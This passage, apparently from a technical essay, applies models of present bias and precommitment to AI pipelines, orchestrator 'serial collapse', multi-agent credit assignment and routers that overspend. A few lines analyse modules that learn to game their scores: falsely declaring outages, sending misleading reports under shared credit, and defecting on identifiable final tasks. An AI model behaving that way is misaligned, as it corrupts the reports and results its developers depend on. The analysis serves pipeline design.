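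Forced handoffs don't change this unless they are very frequent. If every module must hand off at least 5% of its tasks, a task that leaves module 1 is worth about 5.16 on average. Module 1 counts half of that, about 2.58, so it still does better by finishing the task itself for 3. The forced rate has to exceed about 24% before module 1 gains by handing off voluntarily, and 40% before module 2 does. A 5% floor does raise the average result from 3 to about 3.11, because the forced handoffs lead to better work. But the modules go back to refusing as soon as the developers remove the floor, whereas in the two-module example a temporary floor was enough.

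O'Donoghue and Rabin consider whether a little uncertainty could stop the chain from unravelling. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players can cooperate or betray each other over many rounds, a small doubt about the other player's type can sustain cooperation for a long time. They suspect something similar could happen here, but note that each self acts only once and so cannot build a reputation. At most, a later self could learn about its own likely behaviour from what an earlier self did. In the four-module chain, module 2 would hand off only if it believed there was more than a 40% chance that module 3 would too.

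No module in this chain is making a mistake, so better predictions and more exploration won't solve the problem. Fixing it requires changing the scores or the available moves, for instance by letting module 1 bind the other modules to its plan.

### Modules that see only part of the problem

O'Donoghue and Rabin think people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. Someone may know that her later selves will be present-biased but underestimate how strong the bias will be. One way to model this is to separate the weight a module actually gives to later finishes from the weight it believes later modules give to them. In both four-module chains, the true weight is one half. The table shows what happens as the believed weight rises from one half (full sophistication) to 1 (full naivety).

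| Believed weight | Growing rewards: result | Growing costs: result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Module 1, worth 3 | Module 2, cost 5 |
| 0.61 | Module 1, worth 3 | Module 2, cost 5 |
| 0.62 | Module 3, worth 8 | Module 1, cost 3 |
| 0.63 | Module 3, worth 8 | Module 4, cost 13 |
| 1.00 | Module 3, worth 8 | Module 4, cost 13 |

Under partial naivety, the reward chain produces either the sophisticated outcome or the naive one, not something in between. The error makes no difference until the believed weight passes 8/13, or about 0.615. Module 2 then expects module 3 to hand off, and the whole chain switches to the naive outcome.

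In the cost chain, a slightly larger error in the believed weight raises the cost from 3 to 13. At a believed weight of 0.62, module 1 predicts that module 2 will pass the check on and module 3 will do it. Module 1 would count module 3's cost as 4, so it does the check itself at a cost of 3, which is the best possible result. At 0.63, it predicts that module 2 will do the check, so it passes the task on. Module 2 then leaves the check to module 3, which leaves it to module 4, at a cost of 13.

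These jumps occur because each module makes an all-or-nothing choice, and they would be smoother if the modules randomised. Still, improving a module's predictions does not necessarily improve the pipeline's results.

Partial naivety may also persist. O'Donoghue and Rabin see some merit in the objection that naive people will eventually learn that they procrastinate, but note that people often know they are too optimistic about finishing projects and are still too optimistic about the current one. A module that learns from records of the whole pipeline should be better able to correct this error, although it can only learn about modules that actually receive tasks.

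### An agent as a game among its future selves

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, moved the problem from economics to artificial agents. They consider an agent that may live forever, receives a reward at each step, and weighs future rewards differently as it ages. They first show that these weights never make the agent change its plans, in any environment, if and only if the weights at any two ages are proportional over the steps that are still in the future at both ages.

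The four-module chain fails this test. Module 1 gives weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2 to finishes by modules 2, 3 and 4, while module 2 gives them 1, 1/2 and 1/2. If the credit halved at every handoff instead, module 1's weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and module 2's would be 1, 1/2 and 1/4. These are proportional, so both modules would always rank the later finishes in the same order. That chain would also stop at module 1, where finishing would score 3, compared with 2.5, 2 and about 1.6 for finishes by modules 2, 3 and 4. But stopping there would then be the best outcome by module 1's scoring, whereas under the original scoring its best outcome is for module 4 to finish.

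Lattimore and Hutter then consider an agent that knows its weights will change. As in the agent form, they give each decision its own player, but here each player judges the future by its own weights. They prove that this game has a subgame-perfect policy if the agent has finitely many actions and observations and if rewards in the distant future matter less and less. To prove this, they cut the game off at later and later dates, solve each finite version by backward induction, and show that some of these solutions converge to a policy for the endless game.

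Such a policy can be a great improvement. In one of their examples, the agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent cares only about the current step and the next one. A naive agent always prefers to wait one more step for the larger reward, so it waits forever and gets nothing. The equivalent pipeline would be an endless chain of modules, each credited only for its own result and the next module's.

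The game has two subgame-perfect policies. In one, the agent collects at odd-numbered steps and waits at even-numbered ones, so it gets 1/2 at the first step. In the other, it does the reverse and gets 2/3 at the second step. Both are stable because a player whose turn it is to collect knows that the next player would wait, which would push the reward beyond the two steps it cares about. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player could settle the choice of policy by waiting, but they call the general question of how players select a policy "surprisingly understudied".

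Lattimore and Hutter also doubt that an agent should always follow a subgame-perfect policy. Players who agreed on one would have no reason to break the agreement later, but it might still not be a good agreement. The four-module chain supports this doubt, since its only subgame-perfect policy gives module 1 a score of 3, while naive planning gives it 4. They prefer to avoid the problem by giving agents consistent weights from the start.

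Small inconsistencies may not matter much in a short chain. Lattimore and Hutter show that when rewards are between 0 and 1, the first self's loss from naive planning is at most roughly the total difference between the weights of successive selves. If modules give later finishes a weight of 0.95, each handoff adds only 0.05 to this limit. In the thirty-module chain with a weight of 0.9, the differences add up to 2.9, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

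### Learning a sophisticated policy

For a finite chain, a program can find the subgame-perfect policy in one backward pass. At each module, it needs the choices the later modules will actually make and the current module's score for the result. Many reinforcement-learning methods take a shortcut that gives a different answer. They base the value of handing off on the next module's own estimate and apply the discount again at every step.

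In the cost chain, module 3 would pass the task on and estimate its cost at 6.5, half of module 4's 13. The shortcut would halve this again for module 2, giving 3.25, so module 2 would pass the task on instead of doing the check at a cost of 5. Module 1 would also pass it on, and module 4 would end up doing the check at a cost of 13. The correct calculation halves module 4's cost only once for module 2, giving 6.5, so module 2 does the check. In the reward chain, the shortcut happens to give the right actions.

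Developers can avoid this error by training each module on the final results of real runs, scored by that module's own weights, while the later modules stay fixed. A module trained this way becomes sophisticated without making explicit predictions. An orchestrator that writes a complete plan and assumes the sub-agents will follow it is closer to a naive planner, even if it reasons carefully about everything else.

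### Keeping to the plan

A resolute chain would avoid both the refusal and the endless passing, but it is hard to explain why module 3 should hand off when it could score more by finishing the task itself. McClennen argues that a plan can be worth keeping from both the earlier and the later self's point of view. In the reward chain, every module scores more if module 4 finishes than if module 1 does. Modules 1 and 3 each get 6.5 if module 4 finishes, whereas if the task never leaves module 1, module 1 gets 3 and module 3 gets at most 3.

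A defender of sophisticated planning would answer that once module 3 has the task, it can no longer be finished at module 1, and the remaining options are worth 8 and 6.5. A resolute planner can reply that if module 3 were disposed to reason this way, and the earlier modules knew it, the task would never have reached module 3. They disagree about whether a module should compare its options with what is still possible or with what would have happened if the earlier modules had expected it to defect.

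The LessWrong post about self-distrusting agents, also titled *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents*, suggests how people manage to be resolute. Its author thinks people rarely work out how their later selves will respond. A recovering alcoholic stays sober because sobriety has become part of who she is and she expects her later selves to respect it too, not because she has calculated what one drink would do to her predictions about herself. The author conjectures that such a shared identity could replace the calculations, but has not yet proved a theorem about it.

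The modules in a pipeline could share something similar, such as a standing rule to send every task of a certain kind to module 4. Developers can train module 3 to follow such a rule more easily than people can change their own habits. But if they keep tuning module 3 on its original score, which is 1.5 higher for each task it keeps than for each one it hands off, training would gradually teach it to break the rule. Module 2 would then learn to predict this, and the chain would end at module 1 again.

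## Commitment, credit and the right to take control back

In the four-module chain, only module 3 prevents the best result. Modules 1 and 2 would gain if module 4 finished the task, but they predict that module 3 would keep the task, because it would then score 8 instead of 6.5.

The table shows the effect of one change at a time, with sophisticated modules and everything else as before. Again, the calculations for modules are not published findings.

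| Change | Who finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Module 1 | 3 |
| Module 1 cannot finish tasks | Module 2 | 5 |
| Module 2 cannot finish tasks | Module 3 | 8 |
| Module 3 cannot finish tasks | Module 4 | 13 |
| Module 2 gets a bonus of just over 1 for handing off | Module 3 | 8 |
| Module 3 gets a bonus of just over 1.5 for handing off | Module 4 | 13 |
| Module 3's credit for a later finish rises from 1/2 to just over 8/13 | Module 4 | 13 |
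| Module 1 can send tasks straight to module 4 | Module 4 | 13 |

Once module 3 hands off the task, modules 1 and 2 also hand it off, without any change to their own scores. Making the same changes to module 2 gets the task only as far as module 3, which still keeps it.

A single change is also enough in the thirty-module chain, where later finishes get a weight of 0.9 and the sophisticated result is 1. If module 29 cannot finish tasks, module 28 must choose between finishing and handing off to reach module 30. Module 30's result is 1.21 times as large, and after weighting it is still worth 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.09 times as much, so module 28 hands off. Every earlier module does too, and the result rises to 15.9. If the developers instead prevent module 15 from finishing tasks, module 16 finishes and the result is only 4.2.

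### Taking options away

Strotz's consumer binds his later self by removing an option in advance, which economists call precommitment. Schelling (1980) collected everyday examples, such as putting an alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom, or a company dining room that takes lunch orders at 9:30, when people are least hungry, and serves only what was ordered.

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) gives such problems a general form. It represents a task as a graph whose points are stages of progress and whose arrows are steps with costs. A naive planner counts the next step's cost in full but multiplies all later costs, and any reward at the end, by β. It picks the path with the lowest apparent cost, takes one step and recalculates.

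In one example, a student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing is worth 16, and β is one half, so she counts future effort and the reward at half their value. After an idle first week, she counts one project now and one next week as 4 + 2 = 6, and both projects next week as 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits. In the last week, the two projects would take 9 units and the reward counts as 8, so she drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of week two, which deletes a single point from the graph, she does one in each remaining week and passes.

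Kleinberg and Oren note that a planner with consistent preferences never gains from having fewer options. This applies to a planner who compares whole plans. But in the two-module pipeline, where separate teams tune A and B, removing A's ability to finish tasks would help even though the modules share a payoff, because B would then get every task and learn from it. This is the same as a handoff floor of 100%, and the payoff would be very low until B improved.

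The chain with growing costs needs the opposite deletion because its modules pass the task on too often. Suppose the developers remove module 4, so that module 3 has to do any check that reaches it. Sophisticated module 1 now predicts that module 2 will leave the check to module 3, at a cost that module 1 counts as 4. Module 1 therefore does the check itself at a cost of 3, which is the best possible result. Before the change, module 2 did it at a cost of 5. In the naive chain, the cost falls from 13 to 8.

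Removing an option that is never used can also do harm. In the naive chain with growing rewards, module 4 never runs because module 3 finishes every task for a reward of 8, so a developer might remove module 4 as unused. But module 2 hands off only because it predicts that module 4 will finish the task. Without module 4, module 2 compares 5 with half of 8 and keeps the task, and the reward falls from 8 to 5.

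Kleinberg and Oren found a graph of this kind in which the planner reaches the goal, but fails if anything is deleted from the graph. The planner starts out expecting to take one path, finds it too demanding at the fork and finishes by another. It would not have started if the second path had been the only one. They compare this to someone who takes up the violin believing they will become a concert soloist and ends up happily playing at a lower level.

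Such cases make it hard to choose deletions for naive planners. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) proves that finding a set of deletions that gets the planner to the goal is NP-hard. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2016) shows that, unless P = NP, any efficient method for approximating the best set has a guaranteed error that grows with the square root of the graph's size.

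Sophisticated planners are easier to help. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan prove in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) that if such a planner will follow a path to the goal, it will also follow that path when no other path is left. One backward pass through the graph is enough to find a suitable path for a given reward.

One of their graphs has the same structure as the reward chain, with an exit at every stage and a growing prize for leaving later. They repair it by raising the last prize, adding a direct route to the last stage, or deleting the second-to-last exit. On other graphs, these changes differ in how much they help. A sophisticated reward seeker may collect a share of the best reward that shrinks exponentially with the number of stages, and on some graphs the share stays that small even with larger prizes. Adding direct routes guarantees a share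 of at least β/*n*, where *n* is the number of points. Deleting a small fixed fraction of the arrows also reduces the loss from exponential to polynomial.

*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) cautions that the graph model leaves out some known psychological features of inconsistent behaviour. This omission matters less for modules whose weights the developers set themselves, though a trained module may not follow its scores exactly.

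### What a fixed restriction costs

Dean (2022) writes in *Temptation and Self Control* that theory predicts people will want commitment if they are both sophisticated and certain about the future. If they are uncertain, they may later need an option they gave up.

Suppose module 4 is out of service for one task in ten, and only module 3 can detect the outages. If module 3 is never allowed to finish tasks, those tasks contribute nothing and the average result is 11.7. If it is allowed to finish them during an outage, the average is 12.5. At a 10% outage rate, the fixed restriction lowers the average by a fairly small 0.8.

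Handoffs stop suddenly once the outage rate passes 3/13, or about 23%. Module 2 counts a handoff as half of the average result, and above that rate, this is less than the 5 it gets by finishing the task itself. Module 2 then starts keeping tasks, and module 1 predicts this and keeps them too, so the result is 3 again. With the exception for outages, module 2 would continue handing off up to an outage rate of 60%.

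However, a component other than module 3 has to confirm that module 4 is down before this exception applies. If module 3 decides this itself, training will tend to make it declare outages too often.

### Bonuses and shared credit

A bonus leaves module 3 free to respond to outages. If it receives a bonus of 1.6 for each handoff, it scores 8.1 on a normal day by handing off and 8 by keeping the task, so it hands off. When module 4 is down, handing off scores only 1.6 and keeping the task still scores 8, so module 3 finishes the task itself. The average result is 12.5, the same as with the exception, but nobody has to confirm the outage.

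If the modules can transfer part of their scores, module 1 could give module 3 this bonus. Module 1 scores 6.5 when module 4 finishes, so after transferring 1.6 it would still have 4.9, more than the 3 it scores when the chain refuses. Module 2 could not provide the bonus, because it gains exactly 1.5 when module 4 finishes in its place, and module 3 hands off only if the bonus is larger than that. The transfer also has to be binding, because module 1 would score higher by withholding it once module 3 had handed off.

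Raising the final prize is less efficient than rewarding the handoff. Module 3 counts only half of module 4's result, so that result would have to rise by more than 3, from 13 to over 16. In Kleinberg and colleagues' graph, a tiny increase is enough because each prize is already almost 1/β times the one before.

A fixed bonus can make module 3 hand off small tasks that it should finish itself. Suppose a task is worth 2 if module 3 finishes it and 1 if module 4 does. Module 3 scores 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 by handing off, so the pipeline loses half the value. If a task is worth less than 1.6 to module 3, it would hand off even if module 4 were certain to ruin the task. The bonus also has to be permanent, like a floor on handoffs in this chain.

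A larger reward can even stop a sophisticated planner from starting. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which the planner counts the cost of its current step double. The first step costs 3. The planner can then finish directly for 3, or move for free to another point and finish from there for 5.

- With a reward of 9, the planner would give up at the other point, because the last step would count as 10. It therefore finishes directly. Seen from the start, the whole path counts as 6 + 3 = 9, so it is willing to begin.
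- With a reward of 10, it would no longer give up at the other point. After the first step it would prefer to go there, since 5 later looks better than 6 now. From the start this path counts as 6 + 5 = 11, so the planner never begins.
- With a reward of 11, it begins again and takes the more expensive path.

After changing a reward, a pipeline builder should recompute every module's choice, even for modules whose own scores have not changed.

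Shared credit avoids the trouble with small tasks because it grows with the value of the result. If module 3 gets 62% of the credit for a later finish, it hands off whenever module 4's result would be worth at least about 1.61 times its own. It correctly keeps the task when its own result would be worth 2 and module 4's would be worth 1. But it also keeps a task when its own result would be worth 8 and module 4's would be worth 10, so the pipeline loses 2 in value.

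Only full credit makes module 3 hand off exactly when module 4 would do better. If every module gets full credit for later finishes, the modules share one payoff, and training the last module first leads to the best plan again. But each module's score then becomes less informative because it depends on everything that happens afterward. A module that did its part well can score badly because a later one failed, and training would probably need more runs to distinguish a module's own mistakes from later failures. Developers may have introduced partial credit for this reason. In the four-module chain, they can compromise by giving full credit to module 3 alone.

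### Handoffs that module A can reverse

In the two-module example A and B already share all credit, and A refuses because B is likely to fail. A handoff is less risky if A can take the task back. Suppose A can check B's work at a cost *c*, and submit its own answer, worth 1, whenever B's is bad. Assume for now that the check never makes a mistake and that B's failed attempt does no damage. Handing off is then worth

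3*q* + (1 − *q*) − *c* = 1 + 2*q* − *c*.

This is more than 1 whenever *q* is above *c*/2. When *c* is 0.2, A hands off to any B that acts well more than one time in ten, instead of one in three.

The pair that began at *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1, and got stuck under gradient ascent, now escapes. A's slope is 2*q* − *c*, which is zero at that point, while B's is 2*p* = 0.4. B improves at once, which makes A's slope positive, so A begins to hand off more. B learns more slowly per task than before, when its slope was 3*p*, because A's fallback offsets part of the loss when B fails and the final score depends less on B's behaviour. Developers can restore the full signal by scoring B's own answer instead of the one the pipeline submits.

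Checking becomes wasteful once B is good enough that *q* exceeds 1 − *c*, because an unchecked handoff is then worth more (3*q*) than a checked one (1 + 2*q* − *c*). If a check takes 0.2 off the payoff, A should finish tasks itself while *q* is below 0.1, hand off and check while *q* is between 0.1 and 0.8, and hand off without checking above 0.8. A pipeline that still checks when *q* reaches 1 gets 2.8 instead of 3. If a check takes more than 2/3 off the payoff, A should never check.

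The result depends heavily on the check being reliable. If A accepts a fraction *m* of B's bad answers, the threshold rises to (*m* + *c*)/(2 + *m*). If A misses a quarter of them, the threshold doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. If A misses all of them, it reaches 0.4, which is worse than not checking, because A loses *c* to a check that catches nothing. Some work also cannot be undone. If B has sent the email or deleted the files, A's own answer is no longer worth 1.

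Reversible handoffs can also undo a commitment. If module 3 in the four-module chain has to pass every task to module 4 but may replace module 4's result with its own, it will replace it, because it scores 8 by doing so and 6.5 by accepting the result. The earlier modules then go back to keeping tasks. Module 1 would misuse the same right by discarding module 2's result, worth 5, and submitting its own, worth 3. Where modules get unequal credit, the right to take a task back should belong to a checker that scores the same whichever module finishes the task.

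### Reputation from one task to the next

People often keep to plans without outside restrictions or rewards. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that they do this by treating each choice as a precedent. Someone who gives in today has reason to expect that she will give in next time, so more is at stake than today's temptation.

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, turned this idea into a formal model. In it, a person does not know how strong her willpower is and infers it from her past actions. The model requires that she remember what she did but not exactly how tempted she was, because if she recalled her motives perfectly, she would have nothing to learn from her actions. Her self-control improves when she starts out with more confidence in herself, when the situation recurs and when she is more likely to be reminded of her lapses. When Bénabou and Tirole wrote,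 no study had directly tested whether self-reputation makes personal rules work, although one experiment supported the related idea that people resist temptation for fear of giving in again later.

According to the blog post *resolutions and rational bootstrapping* (2009), someone who breaks a promise to herself loses self-trust, so next time she will have to precommit by restricting her own options in advance.

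Reputation could get the four-module chain to hand off tasks. Suppose tasks keep arriving, and modules 1 and 2 hand off until module 3 keeps one, after which module 1 finishes every task itself. Module 3 gains 1.5 by keeping a task but loses at least 3.5 on each later one, because its score falls from 6.5 to at most 3. If it weights each task at *d* times the one before, it hands off whenever *d* is at least 0.3. The threat is credible because sophisticated modules already refuse to hand off when they expect module 3 to keep tasks.

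This works only if the same module 3 faces the consequences. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* raises this point about a model by the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in which a person's "night" self keeps the commitments of her "day" self to build a reputation. The model assumes that the same two selves return every day, although each round is meant to be a different day. That assumption is debatable for people, but it can be literally true for software, because the module that handles tomorrow's task may have the same weights as today's.

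Most modules keep no memory between tasks, but module 3 can still have a reputation if there is a log of how often it hands off and the earlier modules' behaviour depends on that log. It is harder to make module 3's own behaviour respond to the consequences. If developers train it on one task at a time, *d* is zero, and it learns to keep tasks whatever the log contains. They would have to score it over long series of tasks in which the earlier modules react to its record. The end of each series must also be uncertain. If the last task were identifiable, module 3 would learn to keep it. Handing off the task before it would then bring no later benefit, so module 3 would learn to keep that one too, and so on back to the first.

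A developer who controls module 3's training that closely could change its credit directly. Reputation is more useful when another company owns module 3, sets its scores and wants to keep receiving tasks.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a period of outside control makes a person less likely to trust herself afterwards. Similarly, if developers force module 3 to hand off, its record during that period is no evidence of what it will do once it is free to choose. They would learn more by letting it choose whether to hand off on a few test tasks.

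Their other drawback is rigidity. A person who fears looking weak to herself may keep a rule even when breaking it would be sensible, especially if she cannot tell a good excuse from a bad one. Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence that many New York cab drivers work each day until they reach an earnings target and then stop, so they work long hours on the worst days (another study disputes this). Module 3 could behave similarly during an outage. If the earlier modules can't verify that module 4 is down, keeping the task counts against module 3 like any other lapse. When outages are rare and *d* is above about 0.7, module 3 does better to protect its record by handing the task to module 4, even though module 4 will earn nothing.

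## Collapsed delegation and routing in trained AI systems

Developers have reported several trained systems in which one part stops passing work to others. The causes differ, and only some are stuck in the way A and B are. The calculations with A and B are not published findings.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a language model that can act as an orchestrator and run many sub-agents in parallel. During training, such an orchestrator can fall back on doing everything itself. The developers call this "serial collapse" and describe it as a local optimum, meaning that no small change in behaviour improves on it.

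### How the Kimi orchestrator learns to delegate

The orchestrator has one tool for creating a sub-agent with its own instructions and another for assigning it a task. The sub-agents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and training changes only the orchestrator. The developers froze the sub-agents because a team's final answer is weak evidence about each member's work.

The orchestrator's reward for a task is

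*r* = λ₁ *r*(parallel) + λ₂ *r*(finish) + *r*(performance).

The performance term measures the quality of the final result. The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and the finish term rewards it when they complete their subtasks. Without the finish term, the orchestrator could earn the parallel reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The weights on the parallel and finish terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

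The developers also encouraged delegation through the step limit and the choice of training tasks. They limit the length of a run in "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 40 steps. The run uses 41 critical steps. If the sub-agents' 62 steps were divided evenly, it would use 22. Many of the training tasks, such as searching a large number of independent sources, are hard for a single agent to finish within the limits. The prompts do not tell the orchestrator to delegate.

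| Benchmark | Single agent | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark of large tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the version with sub-agents also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. But these figures compare two ways of running a finished model and do not test the training method. Much of the gain on BrowseComp is also possible without sub-agents, since a single agent that discards its history whenever its context gets too long scores 74.9.

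The developers published no training runs with the parallel or finish term removed from the reward, and no figures for how often serial collapse happens. Their training curves show accuracy and parallelism rising together, but this would happen whether the bonus worked or the orchestrator never needed it.

### Is serial collapse the same trap?

In the two-module example, B stays bad because it gets no tasks. If B is instead a frozen sub-agent, its success rate *q* does not change with use, so A's slope, 3*q* − 1, is also constant. If *q* is 0.9, the slope is 1.7 for every handoff rate *p*, so never handing off is not a local optimum, and plain gradient ascent always ends with A handing off every task. If an orchestrator with good frozen sub-agents still collapses, the cause must be the orchestrator or how it explores.

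The orchestrator may delegate too rarely to learn that delegation works. With a softmax policy and *q* at 0.9, *p* takes about 64 units of training time to rise from 0.01 to one half, and about 600 units if it starts at 0.001. Sampling makes this worse. The Kimi training algorithm generates several responses to each problem and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If the orchestrator delegates once in a thousand responses, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a delegating response. A bonus for delegating has no effect in the other groups, because no response earns it. An exploration floor would help. Training tasks that make solo attempts fail would also help, because a rare successful delegation would then earn much more than the group's average.

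The orchestrator may also have an outdated estimate of its sub-agents' abilities. Moonshot first trained it with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones. An orchestrator that had correctly learned to avoid the small sub-agents could keep avoiding the larger ones, just as A kept every task after its developers installed a better B. *Kimi K2.5* does not test this.

The local optimum returns when we include the work the orchestrator must do after it decides to delegate. It has to write instructions for the sub-agents and combine their results, and these skills can still change during training when the sub-agents are frozen. Suppose the sub-agents succeed nine times in ten with good instructions and never with bad ones, and let *q* now be the probability that the orchestrator writes good instructions. Delegating is worth 2.7*q*, so the orchestrator does better alone whenever *q* is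 below about 0.37. While it works alone, it gets no practice at writing instructions. This is the two-module trap again, except that A and B are now two decisions made by the same orchestrator.

Of the three explanations, this one best fits the developers' description of a local optimum. It also explains why the bonus could be temporary. Once the orchestrator writes good instructions, delegating is worthwhile without a bonus, whereas the modules in the four-module chain would go back to keeping tasks when the bonus ended. However, no published experiment distinguishes this explanation from the other two.

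### When the sub-agents learn too

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one model to play both roles. They reward only correct final answers, with no bonus for delegating or for speed. They compare three kinds of reinforcement learning on BrowseComp, each starting from the same fine-tuned model.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps | Speedup |
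|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 | 1.35 |
| Orchestrator only, sub-agents frozen | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 | 1.42 |
| Both roles, shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 | 1.39 |
| Both roles, filtered credit | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 | 1.71 |

The speedup is the total number of steps divided by the number of critical steps, so it equals 1 if nothing runs in parallel. With frozen sub-agents and no parallelism bonus, it rose slightly during training, from 1.35 to 1.42. Frozen sub-agents therefore do not make serial collapse inevitable. But the starting model already delegated, so this run is not evidence about whether an orchestrator that starts out working alone would learn to delegate.

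Under shared credit, every sub-agent gets the same credit as the team. The share of helpful reports fell from 27% to 21%, so these sub-agents got worse while in use. A misleading report can earn credit when the orchestrator succeeds despite it, unlike in the two-module example, where training never makes B worse. Such errors should average out over enough runs, since misleading reports make success less likely, but each update used only four attempts per question.

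Wu and colleagues filter the credit with a separate language model that has access to the correct answer. It labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report cannot lose credit when the team fails, and a harmful one cannot gain credit when the team succeeds. Neutral reports get the team's credit as before. Compared with shared credit, this raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and cut critical steps by about 24%. These two results are better evidence than the improved share of helpful reports, which was measured with the same kind of label used in training.

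The same experiments suggest why a new orchestrator might refuse to delegate. Before this training, the underlying model scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with sub-agents, a difference that may be noise. After the full training, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with sub-agents. An orchestrator that judged delegation by its early results would have seen no reason to use it, even though delegation later added seven points. The two-module trap depends on the same pattern.

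### Why the value of delegating is hard to estimate

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys 84 works on training teams of language-model agents and on related topics. An orchestration trace is a record of a run as a graph of events, such as creating a sub-agent, sending a message or returning a result. To credit a decision to delegate, a developer would want to know

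E[*R* | history, delegate] − E[*R* | history, do not delegate],

where *R* is the final reward and both terms start from the same history. A single run contains only one of the two branches. Zhang points out that the difference is therefore not identifiable from the orchestrator's own runs, unless they cover both choices from comparable histories or the developer adds assumptions.

Comparing the success rates of delegated and undelegated tasks can make delegation look harmful when it helps, because the delegated tasks may be harder. Suppose an orchestrator succeeds at 80% of the easy tasks it does alone and delegates only hard tasks, succeeding at 40% of them. If it could do only 20% of the hard tasks alone, delegating doubles its success rate on them.

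Developers could observe both branches by saving the state just before the decision and running each branch several times from there, much as Du and colleagues' method makes several attempts from each intermediate state. This requires extra runs, which take a lot of compute when each one involves many sub-agents.

According to Zhang, serial collapse happens when the parallelism bonus fades. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to benefit from sub-agents may then stop creating them, so the bonus should shrink gradually. Moonshot has not published its schedule for reducing the bonus, so outsiders cannot check how gradual the reduction has to be.

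The survey also describes "one-dominant-agent collapse", in which an orchestrator keeps delegating but sends nearly everything to one sub-agent that is slightly better than the rest. This is the right choice if the sub-agents are frozen and the tasks are all alike, but it does harm when another sub-agent would be better at some of the tasks, or would become better with more training. Zhang found no general remedy. Systems in which agents debate avoid some of the problem by rewarding diversity. The survey doesn't measure how common the collapse is.

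### Routers that default to the most expensive model

A router chooses which of several models will answer a query, usually before any of them has tried. *When Routing Collapses* (February 2026) reported that as users allow a larger budget, routers increasingly choose the strongest and most expensive model, even for queries that cheaper models answer just as well. The router still hands off many queries, but the cheaper models stop receiving them.

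The paper blamed a mismatch between what routers learn to predict and the choice they have to make. Many routers predict a score for each model and choose the highest. If two models are equally good at a query but the router predicts 0.90 for the cheap one and 0.91 for the expensive one, it chooses the expensive one, which raises the cost without improving the answer. The paper proposed EquiRouter, which learns to rank the models directly. On the RouterBench benchmark, it matched GPT-4's performance at about 17% lower cost than the strongest earlier router.

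A revised version from November, *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026), finds that routers also overspend because they have a standing preference for costly models. A larger budget exposes this preference by making those models available. The paper argues that close calls alone do not account for the overspending. This makes sense, because a router with unbiased errors would choose the more expensive of two equally good models only about half the time.

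A router could develop such a preference simply because strong models do better on average. If it cannot distinguish easy queries from hard ones, its best prediction of each model's performance is that model's average, perhaps 0.85 for the strong model and 0.80 for the cheap one. It then selects the strong model every time.

The revised EquiRouter learns from pairs of models. If one model's result on a query is better by more than a set tolerance, the router learns to rank that model higher. Otherwise it learns to rank the cheaper one higher. Lai and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks. They measured the cost of matching the strongest model's performance as a percentage of the cost of using that model for every query.

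| Benchmark | Best competing router | EquiRouter without the price rule for ties | EquiRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 97.5 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| MMR-Bench | 99.0 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| MixInstruct | 96.5 | 96.7 | 95.2 |
| RouterEval | 87.2 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

On RouterBench, the saving over the best competitor is now 8.6%. The price rule accounts for little of that saving, which weakens an explanation based on ties. Ranking is not enough by itself either, since three existing routers that learn rankings mostly failed to match the strongest model at any level of spending. Without the part of its network that models how each query interacts with each candidate, EquiRouter missed the target on two benchmarks.

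The cost measure also gives no figure for a router whose best score falls even slightly short of the strongest model's. On RouterBench, a simple nearest-neighbour router missed that target with a best score of 0.8049, while EquiRouter reached it with 0.8055.

Other comparisons are less favourable to specialised routers. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), a nearest-neighbour router scores slightly higher at each of five trade-off settings than a router listed as "equi", apparently the earlier EquiRouter. *LLMRouterBench*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, compared ten methods on more than 400,000 instances. The models had complementary strengths, but many routing methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

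Routing may be difficult because a query alone does not reveal which model will fail on it, and no change to the router's objective can supply that information. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) identifies four common faults in commercial routers, including a failure to recognise difficult queries and a poor selection of models. When the pair of models was well chosen, a router built to avoid the other faults still did no better than random choice, within noise.

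None of this is an example of the two-module trap, because the models are fixed and the router's training data already covers the choices it ends up avoiding. RouterBench records every model's result on every query, so more exploration would add nothing to that data.

### Routers that default to the cheapest model

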